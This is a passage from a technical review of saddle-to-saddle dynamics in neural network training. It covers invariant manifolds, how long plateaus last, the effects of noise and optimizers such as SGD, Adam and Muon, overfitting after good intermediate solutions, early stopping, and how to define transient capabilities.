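| One unit is a weighted sum of others | Output is linear in the input weights | Linear, fully connected and convolutional |

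The last column comes from their simulations of six two-layer networks. None of the networks visited the plain copies that Fukumizu and Amari described, so the other relationships are needed to explain what training does.

For example, two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional during training. Suppose the first neuron's input and output weights are those of the second multiplied by a positive factor γ. Its activation is then γ times as large, so its output weight changes γ times as fast. Its input weights also change γ times as fast, because their rate of change is proportional to the output weight. The ratio therefore stays at γ, and the pair acts like a single neuron whose output weight is (1 + γ²) times that of the second neuron.

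In all four cases, we can remove one unit and adjust the others without changing the function. The effective width is the number of units that remain after all such removals, and gradient flow on the manifold cannot increase it. For the earlier matrix with singular values 4 and 2, a linear network whose weights start exactly along the stronger mode converges to the matrix of twos and stays there, even with a thousand hidden neurons.

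In one saddle-to-saddle step, a small push breaks just one relationship and moves the weights onto a manifold with one more effective unit. Gradient flow stays on this manifold, so if it converges, it reaches a stationary point that needs at most one more unit than the last.

None of this depends on the data. Zhao and colleagues use a similar idea for diagonal linear networks. They call a manifold structurally invariant if gradient flow preserves it for every dataset and every analytic loss. For instance, if both weights of a coefficient are zero, the coefficient stays at zero.

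### Separation between directions

Random weights almost never satisfy any of these relationships exactly. Training can still stay close to an invariant manifold if one part of the weights grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

In a two-layer linear network, this happens through silent alignment. While the weights are tiny, the strongest mode outgrows the others. All units follow the same equations, so this mode grows at the same rate in each of them, and the units' weight vectors become nearly proportional to one another.

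This separation depends on the data, which determine the singular values. The random initialization determines only how much each unit contributes. A unit that starts with twice as much of the strongest mode as another still has twice as much when the loss drops. All units therefore share the new mode, and the weight matrices have low rank but few entries close to zero. At the next saddle, the process repeats with the remaining modes.

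### Separation between units

In linear attention with separate key and query weights, each head behaves like a chain of three small weights. If all three equal v, then in suitable units of time,

dv/dt = v².

Dividing by v² shows that 1/v falls at a constant rate of 1, so

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

The difference between any two units' values of 1/v therefore never changes. Suppose one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, so 1/v starts at 100 and 200. At time 99, the first unit has reached 1, and the second is at 1/101, or about 0.0099. The first has grown a hundredfold, while the second has roughly doubled. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the second would have reached 0.5 when the first reached 1.

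If the starting values were ten times smaller, the second unit would be at 0.001 when the first reached 1, so its size at that point is proportional to α. Even a unit that starts at 0.0099, only 1% below the first, is half as large as the first when the first reaches 1.

This separation comes from the random start and occurs even if the data favor no direction. It leaves one unit large and the rest close to zero, so the network's weights are near the manifold where all but one unit have zero weights. On the next plateau, one of the remaining small units outgrows the others in the same way. The resulting weights are sparse, so the network is easier to prune than one that spreads each mode over all its units.

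For other activation functions, Zhang and colleagues look at the lowest power of u in φ near zero. Directions separate first if that power is one, and units separate first if it is two. The function z tanh(z) is approximately z² for small z, and a network using it learned one unit at a time. For higher powers, they conjecture that units separate even more strongly. For example, if dv/dt = v³, a unit that starts at 0.005 would still be below 0.006 when one that started at 0.01 reached 1.

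### How the individual cases compare

| Network | What "simple" means | Spare units on a plateau | What makes one part grow first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Low rank | Combinations of the others | Singular values of the data |
| Diagonal linear | Few active coefficients | Close to zero | Slopes set by the data |
| Two-layer ReLU | Few distinct neurons | Proportional or close to zero | The data and each neuron's initially active examples |
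| Linear attention, separate keys and queries | Few heads | Close to zero | Mainly random initial sizes |

The distinction between directions and units is clearest for linear networks and linear attention. In a diagonal linear network, however, each unit handles one feature, so a direction is also a unit. The data determine which unit grows first, yet the weights are sparse. The number of active coefficients doesn't have to rise at every jump. In the two-feature example, it went from 0 to 1, stayed at 1, and then rose to 2.

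Two-layer ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs combine both influences. Their small neurons grow exponentially, as in a linear network, but at different rates because they start out active on different examples. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks generally separate by direction because ReLU is piecewise linear.

When transformers predict the next token or state, their early solutions use a short context, relying on overall frequencies before using the preceding token. These solutions fit the saddle-to-saddle account less neatly, because the gradient on such a plateau may be small but nonzero, as in the Markov-chain experiments. With cross-entropy loss, as *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* notes, a narrow network may also have no finite stationary point to embed, and a wide network would contain only approximate versions of such a point.

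The account does not cover two other cases. In the staircase problems, each step adds relevant inputs, but the theorems concern the number of units. Nobody has shown that the transformers that temporarily learn ridge regression use fewer effective heads at that stage, or that their gradient vanishes there.

### Which parts have proofs

The results on embedded stationary points and invariant manifolds are theorems that cover layers inside deep networks, including attention with softmax. The results on separation concern two-layer networks and describe simplified equations that hold only when the weights are near zero. Zhang and colleagues rely on heuristic arguments and simulations for the rest of each step, when the weights follow an invariant manifold to the next saddle.

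In two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, the first and second singular values of the first-layer weights grew at the same time as the first and second drops in the loss. The third stayed near zero. The account predicts this for two outputs, but the result does not show that the gradient nearly vanished on the plateau.

A complete proof would have to establish how close the weights must be to an invariant manifold to reach its stationary point before they drift away, and which stationary point comes next. A linear network with four distinct modes has six stationary functions of rank 2, and effective width alone does not distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues name diagonal linear networks as the only case with a proof of the full path, but earlier theorems for ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs and linear networks with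 whitened inputs also cover every step. Martin and colleagues point out that without whitening, the order in which a linear network learns its modes may depend on the path it takes.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In diagonal linear networks, the next saddle also depends on the tiny weights left over from earlier plateaus.

For deep networks, they conjecture that the type of separation depends on how a unit's output varies with its own weights. A three-layer linear network and a linear attention head both multiply three sets of weights. But all units in the linear network's second hidden layer share the first layer's weights, so each unit's output is linear in its own input weights, and directions should separate. In attention, each head has its own key and query weights, so heads should separate. Their simulations agree with both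 predictions.

In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, a solution can also be simple because it uses fewer layers. In simulations of four-layer networks, the weights in the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others grew, so a network that skipped two layers learned much like a two-layer one. Such a network might become more complex by starting to use more layers.

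It is also unknown whether the four constructions account for all stationary points. If they did, the network would compute a function at every true saddle plateau that a narrower network could also compute.

### When the steps do not appear

According to Zhang and colleagues, saddle-to-saddle dynamics requires the weights to start near an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, and to leave each saddle along a manifold with only a few more effective units.

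Networks with tanh units can fail the second requirement. For small z, tanh(z) is close to z, so the neurons first line up as in a linear network, with different lengths. Once the weights are larger, tanh is no longer proportional to its input. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. Neurons that point in the same direction but differ in length then no longer have proportional outputs, and gradient flow stops keeping their weights proportional. No mechanism then leads the network to a saddle with one effective neuron. The first plateau still occurs, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

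Large random initial weights do not meet the first requirement because they are almost never close to a manifold of low effective width. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance to such manifolds, rather than the size of the weights, determines how strongly a network learns features.

A linear network also has no intermediate plateaus when its singular values are equal, because all modes leave zero together. Nor are there intermediate plateaus when a single unit can fit the data, as in linear networks with one input or one output and in linear attention with merged key and query matrices.

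### Plateaus without a start near a saddle

The first requirement involves a manifold rather than a saddle, and Zhang and colleagues found that a network can start far from every saddle and still reach plateaus later. They initialized a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially from the start, then stalled and dropped in steps.

With the matrix whose singular values are 4 and 2, a network can skip the plateau at zero and still visit the rank-one solution. Suppose the stronger mode starts at strength 1 and the weaker one at 10^-6. The gradient is large at first, and the stronger mode reaches 90% of its target by time 0.4. The loss, half the summed squared error, falls from 6.5 to about 2 and stays there until the weaker mode reaches half its target at time 3.6.

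Pretraining can produce a similar start. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyzes networks in which some coefficients already have ordinary size and the rest start near zero. The running sums that determine a diagonal network's path start at 1 or −1 for pretrained coefficients, instead of 0. A pretrained coefficient can therefore change size immediately, but for it to become active with the opposite sign, its sum has to travel twice as far as a sum that starts at 0.

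## What sets how long each solution lasts

A network stays at a visited solution until the next component, such as a mode, a coefficient or a neuron, has grown large enough to change the function. When that growth is exponential, the duration of the stay equals the logarithm of the factor by which the component still has to grow, divided by its growth rate at the current solution.

The distance left depends on the initial scale and on how much the component grew at earlier saddles. The table below compares the cases.

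| Network | Length of the stay | Dependence on α | What sets the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear, whitened inputs | (1/s_(k+1) − 1/s_k) ln(1/α) | Logarithmic | Singular value of the next mode |
| Diagonal linear | (distance left for the running sum / slope) × ln(1/α) | Logarithmic | Slope of the next coefficient |
| Two-layer ReLU, perpendicular inputs | ((1 − progress) / rate) × ln(1/α) | Logarithmic | Outputs of the neuron's unfitted examples |
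| Diagonal attention heads | (distance left for the exponent / slope) × ln(1/α) | Logarithmic | Slope of the next product of weights |
| r ≥ 3 small layers, first plateau | Order α^(−(r−2))/Γ | Power law | Correlation between inputs and output |
| Linear attention, separate keys and queries | About 1/(λ²v0) | Order 1/α | Variance λ of the next input direction |
| Leap of k ≥ 2 inputs out of d | Order d^(k−1) steps of SGD | None; d sets the starting size | Number of inputs that must grow together |

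The rule covers the first four rows, whose formulas give the time from one jump to the next. The flat part of the loss curve is shorter than this, because the jumps also take time.

### Where growth is not exponential

With three small layers, the first doubling of the weights takes half the wait, so the starting size matters much more than under exponential growth.

High-dimensional inputs have a similar effect, because random initial weights barely overlap with any given direction. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) studies a single neuron with N inputs that learns one of K hidden features without labels. The neuron follows a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a weight when its input and the neuron's output are active together. Its random initial weights overlap with the nearest feature by only about √(2 ln K/N). The gradient is proportional to the square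 of this overlap if the features have asymmetric distributions, and to its cube if the distributions are symmetric. Noise from single examples also accumulates over all N weights, which limits the step size.

The resulting learning time is proportional to N²/ln K in the asymmetric case and N³/(ln K)² in the symmetric case, so doubling the number of inputs, N, multiplies it by four and eight respectively. These powers of N match those for leaps of three and four inputs. In Brito's simulations of the asymmetric case, with as many features as inputs, the learning time, averaged over 100 runs, followed the predicted curve.

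### The scale and structure of the initial weights

Raising α from 10^-6 to 10^-3 halves the time spent near each solution in the cases with exponential growth. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, it makes that time about a thousand times shorter.

Zhang and colleagues varied the initial weights, the data and the number of units separately, using two-layer linear networks and linear attention. Larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus because the weights then pass farther from each saddle.

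The structure of the initial weights can matter more than their size. Starting from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, as in the previous section, removes only the first plateau. For the later plateaus, the size of the perturbation replaces α in the rule, so making the low-rank part larger would not remove them.

### The spread of the singular values

In the same simulations, the data had three modes whose singular values were proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ) and added up to 1. A larger κ makes the spectrum steeper. For a linear network with whitened inputs, the rule gives these times, in units of ln(1/α):

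| κ | Singular values | Jump times | Stay at rank 1 | Stay at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 | 2.3, 3.2, 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 1.8, 3.7, 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.08 | 1.4, 5.4, 12.3 | 4.1 | 6.8 |

A steeper spectrum lengthens the intermediate plateaus. It also shortens the first plateau, but only because the spectrum's total is fixed, so a steeper spectrum gives the strongest mode a larger share.

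Zhang and colleagues found that lowering κ shortened the plateaus in both models. At κ = 0, the linear network kept only its initial plateau. Linear attention still had several, because its heads start at different sizes.

### Repetition and the size of the dataset

Other properties of the data affect the growth rate. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained models to find the one relevant token in a sequence of T tokens and apply a linear map to its d entries. Attention starts uniform, so the relevant token gets 1/T of the weight. In a simplified attention layer, the growth rate near the start is 1/(T√d). The trained quantities all start at zero, and a small constant gradient moves them away from zero, so α plays no role.

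If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, the rate is B times as high as when it appears once. Doubling B halved the plateau's length in simulations of this layer and shortened it by about 43% in a two-layer transformer.

In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), Sahasrabudhe trained a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights to complete short strings. Each string has K possible completions, and a selector in the prompt determines which one is correct. At first the network does not use the selector and gives all K completions the same probability, so the loss stalls at ln K. The length of this plateau depended on the size of the dataset but not on K. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps.

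### The number of units

In a linear network, each unit contributes to every mode. Doubling the number of units roughly doubles a mode's starting strength, which shortens the time before the mode is learned by only (ln 2)/(2s), or about 0.35/s. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, adding units to a linear network that already had enough barely changed the loss curve.

Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus. Each plateau ends when the largest remaining small head becomes large, so its length depends on the gaps between the heads' starting values. Suppose these values are evenly spaced up to 0.01 and each head's value v follows dv/dt = v², so that it becomes large at time 1/v(0). With four heads, the first two become large at times 100 and 133; with eight, at 100 and 114. If the starting values are random, adding heads also tends to raise the largest one, which shortens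 the first plateau.

### How noise limits the wait

Gradient flow sets no upper limit on a stay, because the weights can start as close to a saddle as we like. Random kicks that do not depend on the weights do set a limit. Kicks of typical size ζ soon move the weights about that far along the escape direction, and exponential growth does the rest. *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs* (2013) gives the average time to pass a saddle under weak noise as

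(1/λ) ln(h/ζ),

plus a constant, where λ is the growth rate along the escape direction and h is the size of the neighborhood around the saddle. This is the earlier rule with the noise in place of the starting distance. With λ = 1 and h = 1, weights that start 10^-12 from the saddle would take 27.6 units of time to leave without noise. Noise of size 10^-4 reduces this to about 9.2.

The formula comes from the study of heteroclinic networks, which are sets of saddles connected by paths from one to another. *Noisy heteroclinic networks* (2007) proves that if we divide time by ln(1/ζ), the motion becomes a series of instantaneous jumps between saddles as ζ goes to zero. As α goes to zero, training has the same limit. Without noise, a path around a cycle of saddles can come closer to them and slow down more with every lap. In the simulations of *A hierarchical heteroclinic network* (2018), noise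 prevented this slowdown, and the average stay was linear in the logarithm of the noise strength.

### Why batch noise is different

Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how this noise affects each mode when the weights are aligned and balanced. For two layers and exact labels, the variance it adds per unit of time to a mode of strength a is

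8(η/b)(s − a)²a²,

where η is the step size and b the batch size. The noise is strongest when the mode is at half strength and vanishes at a = 0, where the mode has yet to grow. Errors in the labels do not change this.

Near the saddle, batch noise therefore changes a small mode by a random percentage of its size instead of a fixed amount. If a mode is a million times smaller, its random changes are too, so the noise does not limit how long the network can stay near the saddle. The invariant manifolds described in the previous section lead to the same conclusion, because a gradient step on any batch keeps the weights on them.

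A weight can even grow more slowly when its percentage growth varies randomly from step to step. Multiplying it by 1.2 and then by 1.0 increases it by 20%, while multiplying it by 1.1 twice increases it by 21%. Corlouer and colleagues trained networks with 12 inputs and found that SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. Their equations explain the order better than the timing. A simulation of the continuous-time approximation learned all the modes by time 30, but actual SGD took until time 200.

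### Two general theorems about escaping saddles

General results about saddles include both very slow and very fast escapes. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes near d saddles. From a random start in a cube, gradient descent needs exponentially many steps in d to escape them.

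The time spent at each saddle grows multiplicatively because a variable that has to grow at a later saddle shrinks at the earlier ones. Suppose each such variable shrinks at rate 2 at the earlier saddles and then grows at rate 1 at its own. Each stay then lasts twice as long as all the earlier ones together, so passing ten saddles takes almost 20,000 times as long as passing the first.

This does not happen on the small-initialization paths for which we have formulas. In a linear network with whitened inputs, the weaker modes keep growing, so the last one jumps at a time of about ln(1/α) divided by the smallest singular value. In a diagonal network, a coefficient's running sum can move away from the limit it later reaches, but it always stays between −1 and 1, so the remaining logarithmic distance is never more than 2 ln(1/α). The network can still stay at a solution for a long time if the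 slope is small.

In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that small random displacements are enough to escape saddles quickly. Their algorithm runs gradient descent and occasionally moves the weights to a random nearby point when the gradient is small. The number of steps it needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of the dimension. On the function that Du and colleagues constructed, this algorithm takes about the same time at every saddle.

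Ordinary training adds no such displacements, and batch noise is a poor substitute for them if it vanishes along the direction of escape. The theorem guarantees escape only from strict saddles, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the saddle at zero may not be strict in a deep network with small weights, so the algorithm could stop there without violating the theorem. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the guarantee to stochastic gradients, but its algorithm still adds separate perturbations.

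*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) conjectures that SGD with a constant step size η takes on the order of η^(−4/3) steps, or a training time of order η^(−1/3), to pass a saddle where the curvature vanishes but the third derivative of the loss does not. The loss has this form along the line where three small weights grow together. Noise would then limit the wait even as α goes to zero, but the limit would be a power of the step size rather than a logarithm. Noise that vanishes at the saddle would not provide such a limit.

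### Batch size and step size in a transformer

Sahasrabudhe found that raising the step size from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. If training had followed gradient flow, the plateau should have shortened to about 315 steps, because each larger step covers more training time. At a step size of 0.005, training failed to converge.

Batch size had a weaker effect. With batches of 32, the network processed about 742,000 examples before the loss dropped, compared with 410,000 for batches of 128 or 256 and 512,000 for batches of 512.

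The plateau appears to be near a saddle. For K = 20, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the loss curved downward only slightly in the direction of escape. Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise mostly moves the weights along the steep directions and makes it harder for them to follow the shallow one, but did not measure the direction of the noise.

Most of these results come from a single random start per setting. In the experiments with several starts, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22% and 71% of its mean, so the batch-size effect could be due to chance. The step-size effect is larger and consistent across the settings tested, but steps nearly too large for stable training could slow progress even without batch noise.

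### Adam and weight decay

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A small but steady gradient therefore produces steps of normal size, which should shorten plateaus. Zucchet and colleagues tested this in a one-layer, one-head transformer. The plateau length was proportional to about d^1.44 T^1.07 with SGD and d^1.31 T^0.57 with Adam. Doubling the sequence length T thus made the plateau 110% longer with SGD and 48% longer with Adam.

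Adam was up to almost 100 times faster overall, although the factor also depends on the step size chosen for each method. Adam does not remove plateaus altogether, because it divides by the gradient's typical size, and when batch noise is much larger than the average gradient, the average step is still small. This may be why Sahasrabudhe's transformer stalled for thousands of steps even though it used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

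Weight decay lowers the growth rate. In the two-weight network, adding the penalty (μ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss changes the growth rate at zero from s to s − μ. A mode with a singular value below μ never leaves the saddle, and weaker modes lose a larger share of their growth rate. For singular values 4 and 2, a penalty with μ = 0.5 keeps the network at the rank-one solution about 50% longer. Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that in diagonal networks that start from large weights, a penalty can instead cause a late jump to a sparse solution.

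### Muon can reverse the order

Muon, a recent optimizer used to train large models, changes the length of the plateaus and the order of learning. It keeps the directions of each gradient matrix but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) analyzes a version without momentum or weight decay on a two-layer linear problem.

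Once the weights are aligned, each of their singular values grows by η per step, regardless of its size or target. A mode with singular value s is complete when the weights along it reach √s, which takes about √s/η steps. All modes grow at the same time, so the weakest finish first. For example, modes with singular values 4 and 2 finish after about 2/η and 1.4/η steps. Reducing α from 10^-3 to 10^-6 changes these times by only 0.001/η steps, whereas it nearly doubles the jump times under gradient flow.

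Gradient flow and Muon also pass through different intermediate functions. When learning the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), a network trained with gradient flow passes through the matrix of twos. With Muon, both modes have strength 2 when the weaker one finishes, so the network computes the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). It does not stay there, because the stronger mode keeps growing at the same speed.

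Rhee and colleagues confirmed the reversed order on a 32-by-32 matrix with singular values 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on. At their step size of 0.005, the formula gives about 110 steps for the weakest mode and 630 for the strongest. They support their account with calculations and simulations rather than full proofs. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) solves a simplified version exactly and also finds that each component moves at constant speed and reaches its target in finite time.

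Fixed-size steps make the weights oscillate around their targets, so the step size has to shrink for training to converge. Large steps can also trap badly aligned weights near zero. For example, if two weights start at −α and α and the step size is 2α, each step swaps their signs.

### How large the tested models were

Most of these influences have been measured only in small models. The simulations of width, spectrum and initial scale used two-layer networks with three modes, and those of batch noise and Muon used small linear problems. The comparison of SGD and Adam used a single attention head, and the transformer in the step-size experiment had about 600,000 weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the initial scale in a larger vision transformer, but they tracked the rank of the learned weights, not how long the plateaus lasted.

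## When a visited solution is a transient capability

Gradient flow never raises the training loss, so a transient capability can only show up in another measure, such as accuracy, the answer to a single question, the error on new inputs, or the strength of a pattern inside the network. By these measures, each ability in the earlier cases has one of three outcomes.

| Fate of the ability | What later steps do | Examples |
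|---|---|---|
| Kept | Add components that leave it intact | Predicting that canaries move; training examples that a ReLU network with perpendicular inputs has fitted |
| Corrected or replaced | Cancel, remove or outweigh what produced it | Illusory correlations; coefficients that switch off; transient ridge |
| Lost to noise | Fit random errors in the training data | The noisy matrix below |

Abilities are easiest to keep when later components do not counteract earlier ones. When training corrects or replaces an ability, the change fits the training data better. But a change that fits noise in the data can make the network worse at its intended task.

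### Fitting noise after a good solution

Suppose the true relation between two inputs and two outputs is a single mode with singular value 3. Measurement errors turn the training data into a matrix with singular values 3.1 and 0.5, and for simplicity they leave the directions of the modes unchanged. A two-layer linear network trained on this matrix learns a mode of strength 3.1 and then a mode of strength 0.5 that is pure noise. With aligned weights and a0 = 10^-6, the half-strength formula gives these times:

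| Time | Mode strengths | Squared error on the training matrix | Squared error on the true matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.4 | (0, 0) | 9.86 | 9 |
| 2.4 to 13.1 | (3.1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| After 13.1 | (3.1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.26 |

The second jump removes the remaining training error and makes the true error 26 times larger. When training starts from a0 = 10^-12, the good solution lasts from about time 4.6 to time 26.9.

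A network with a single weight matrix that starts from zero has almost no such window, because it learns both modes at the same relative speed. Its lowest error on the true matrix is 0.23, only slightly below its final error of 0.26.

Real noise also tilts the directions of the modes. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, calculated this effect for a true matrix with a few modes and independent noise in every training output. For a large square matrix, with the noise scaled so that the noise matrix has singular values between 0 and 2, a true mode of strength s above 1 appears in the training data with strength s + 1/s, while a weaker one leaves no usable trace.

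A true mode of strength 3 therefore appears with strength 3.33, stronger than all the noise modes, and the network learns it first. This lowers the test error from 1 to 0.26, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and enough hidden units, fitting the noise then raises the error to about 11. The good solution lasts from 0.3 to 0.5 in rescaled time. The error then rises smoothly instead of jumping because the noise modes are closely spaced.

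These formulas closely matched simulations of aligned networks. Networks with random initial weights learned slightly later but reached almost the same lowest test error. Networks with leaky ReLU units, which weaken negative inputs instead of blocking them, also improved in stages and later overfitted. They began to overfit earlier than linear networks, and Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise modes can attach to strong modes that a nonlinear network has already learned.

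### Early stopping

Stopping training while the network is near the better intermediate solution preserves that solution. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes early stopping in matrix factorization as a way to choose a low-rank approximation, with the stopping time determining the rank.

The best time to stop is usually slightly before the network settles. In the two-mode example, the stronger mode passes through 3 at time 2.96 before settling at 3.1, and the error on the true matrix is almost zero at that time. When the directions are tilted, the best strength for the true mode of 3 is 2.67, well below the 3.33 that training reaches.

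If there are several true modes, no stopping time is ideal for all of them, because the strongest overshoots its best value while the weaker ones are still growing. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore propose a method that doesn't use gradient descent. It estimates the best strength for each true mode from the training data, shrinks each mode to that strength and discards the other modes. In their theory, its test error is never higher than that of early stopping.

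The true matrix is unknown in practice, so choosing the stopping time requires other information. One option is to stop when the error on held-out data is lowest. *The power of small initialization in noisy low-tubal-rank tensor recovery* (2026) tests this on recovering multi-dimensional arrays from noisy measurements. With small initial weights, the method gave an error very close to the lowest error of a baseline method, without any prior knowledge of the target.

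*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* instead derives a stopping rule from the gradient for sparse regression with random Gaussian inputs. With enough examples and large enough true coefficients, the limiting path finds every relevant feature before it adds any new irrelevant one. The rule requires an upper bound on the number of features that pretraining missed, wrongly included or gave the wrong sign.

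Larger initial weights shorten the first plateau, but *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) points out that their influence can persist indefinitely and harm generalization when the inputs have many dimensions.

### Whether the best-generalizing weights are a saddle

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, propose that training typically follows a "saddle-saddle-attractor scenario". The network first passes a saddle that causes a plateau, then passes a second saddle near the best-generalizing weights, and finally settles at a solution that fits the noise.

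The optimal region is the set of weights with zero generalization error. One can prove that, with noisy training data, this region almost surely contains no point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. At weights that compute the true function, the remaining training errors are exactly the noise. The gradient is therefore an average of random noise values, each multiplied by the slope of the prediction, which is almost never exactly zero.

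They nevertheless write in their conclusion that the target weights "become saddles" whenever there is noise. Taken literally, this contradicts the proof, because the gradient at a saddle is zero. The two statements are compatible if the saddle is near the optimal region but outside it. In the two-mode matrix example, the saddle is at strengths (3.1, 0) and the true function is at (3, 0). The network passes the true function while the stronger mode is still growing at a speed of 0.6.

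Maleknia and Sato trained a network of two tanh neurons to learn the function 2 tanh(x) from 100 noisy points. One neuron could represent this target, so the likely saddle is the best one-neuron fit to the data, embedded in the two-neuron network. As the noise shrinks, this fit approaches the target. They leave open how the distance between the saddle and the optimal region depends on the noise.

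Training ran for two million steps, and its early stages were nearly identical with and without noise. Near the optimum, the training error stayed flat with noise but fell again without it. There were two unstable directions on the first plateau and typically one near the optimum, which is consistent with a second saddle that is harder to leave.

Maleknia and Sato prove that with high probability only one function reaches the lowest training loss, if there are at least as many examples as weights, the weights stay bounded, and the noise is small. The idea that training visits saddles on the way to this function is a conjecture based on a four-weight network. Zhang and colleagues doubt that tanh networks generally move from saddle to saddle, so tests in larger networks are needed to see whether this behavior is typical.

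### A fading mistake is not a capability

The network's prediction that salmon can fly rises and then falls, but it is never correct, so its decline should not count as a lost capability. If it did, any visited solution could qualify, because we could define the network's outputs there as the correct answers and the score would necessarily peak at that solution. The score must therefore come from a task chosen independently of the visited solution.

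*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behavior whose average score, over a range of questions and prompts, is significantly above a baseline. The score must also survive small changes in meaning. This definition separates the cases fairly well:

- The rank-one solution of the noisy matrix qualifies, because it predicts well for new inputs in general and clearly beats always predicting zero.
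- Transient ridge qualifies if the questions come from new tasks.
- The salmon's flight does not qualify if the score rewards correct answers.
- Attention to frequent tokens, which rises and falls in the focus–dilution cycle, is an internal pattern. It qualifies only if performance on some task rises and falls with it.

A single question is weak evidence that a capability is transient. The diagonal network with two features fit one training example exactly, then incorrectly, then exactly again, even though it was getting closer to the true coefficients overall.

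### What thresholds create and hide

Whether an ability counts as transient can depend on the pass mark. In the noisy matrix example, different limits on the squared error against the true matrix lead to different conclusions:

| Pass mark | When the network passes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | From 2.6 onwards |
| Below 0.1 | From 2.7 to 13.5 |
| Below 0.005 | From 2.9 to 3.2 |

The ability is permanent under the loosest error limit, but under the strictest it disappears before the network settles at the good solution, whose error is 0.01. The continuous error shows the full course of training, including the brief minimum.

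If a single continuous score only improves, applying a pass mark to it cannot produce a decline, but the number of passes across several questions can decline even as the average error improves. Suppose the errors on two questions go from (1, 2) to (0.4, 2) and then to (0.6, 0.6). The average squared error falls from 2.5 to 2.08 to 0.36. But if an answer passes when its error is below 0.5, the number of passes goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

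Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* raised a similar objection to claims that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the correct answer improves smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of these cases but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores and internal representations during single training runs.

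*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that learned addition from different random seeds. It uses a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, instead of exact-match accuracy, and the networks still fell into separate clusters. Averaging over seeds could therefore hide abrupt changes. For example, if ten networks each lose an ability suddenly but at different times, their average score declines gradually.

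### Abilities whose parts remain in the weights

An ability can disappear from a network's outputs while most of what produced it remains in the weights. In the noisy matrix example, the true mode keeps its strength of 3.1 to the end of training, and deleting the weaker mode from the final weights brings the error on the true matrix back to 0.01 without further training. But a diagonal network that switches off a coefficient would have to relearn it from tiny weights.

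Singh and colleagues found that parts of the mechanism for in-context learning survived in their two-layer transformer as the ability faded. In copies of the network saved throughout training, they replaced the second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Except in the earliest stage, these hybrids showed nearly the same rise and fall of in-context learning as the original network. The final second layer could therefore still support in-context learning when combined with a first layer from earlier in training.

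They also trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve. Networks trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, but a network given the second layer and output weights from the end of the earlier run learned quickly. The later, partly memorized strategy therefore kept components that in-context learning needs.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Singh and colleagues changed or retrained weights in their experiments, so their results do not show that in-context learning was latent in this sense. They do show that a falling score alone is not enough to determine how much of an ability training has removed.

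### Evidence that a fading ability was a visited saddle

The three possible explanations for the loss of transient ridge apply to any fading ability: the network leaves a saddle, noise pushes it out of a local minimum, or it drifts down a gentle slope. All three can produce the same score curve, but they lead to different results in the following tests.

| Test | Saddle | Local minimum | Gentle slope |
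|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the full training loss | Approaches zero as α shrinks | Close to zero | Small but nonzero |
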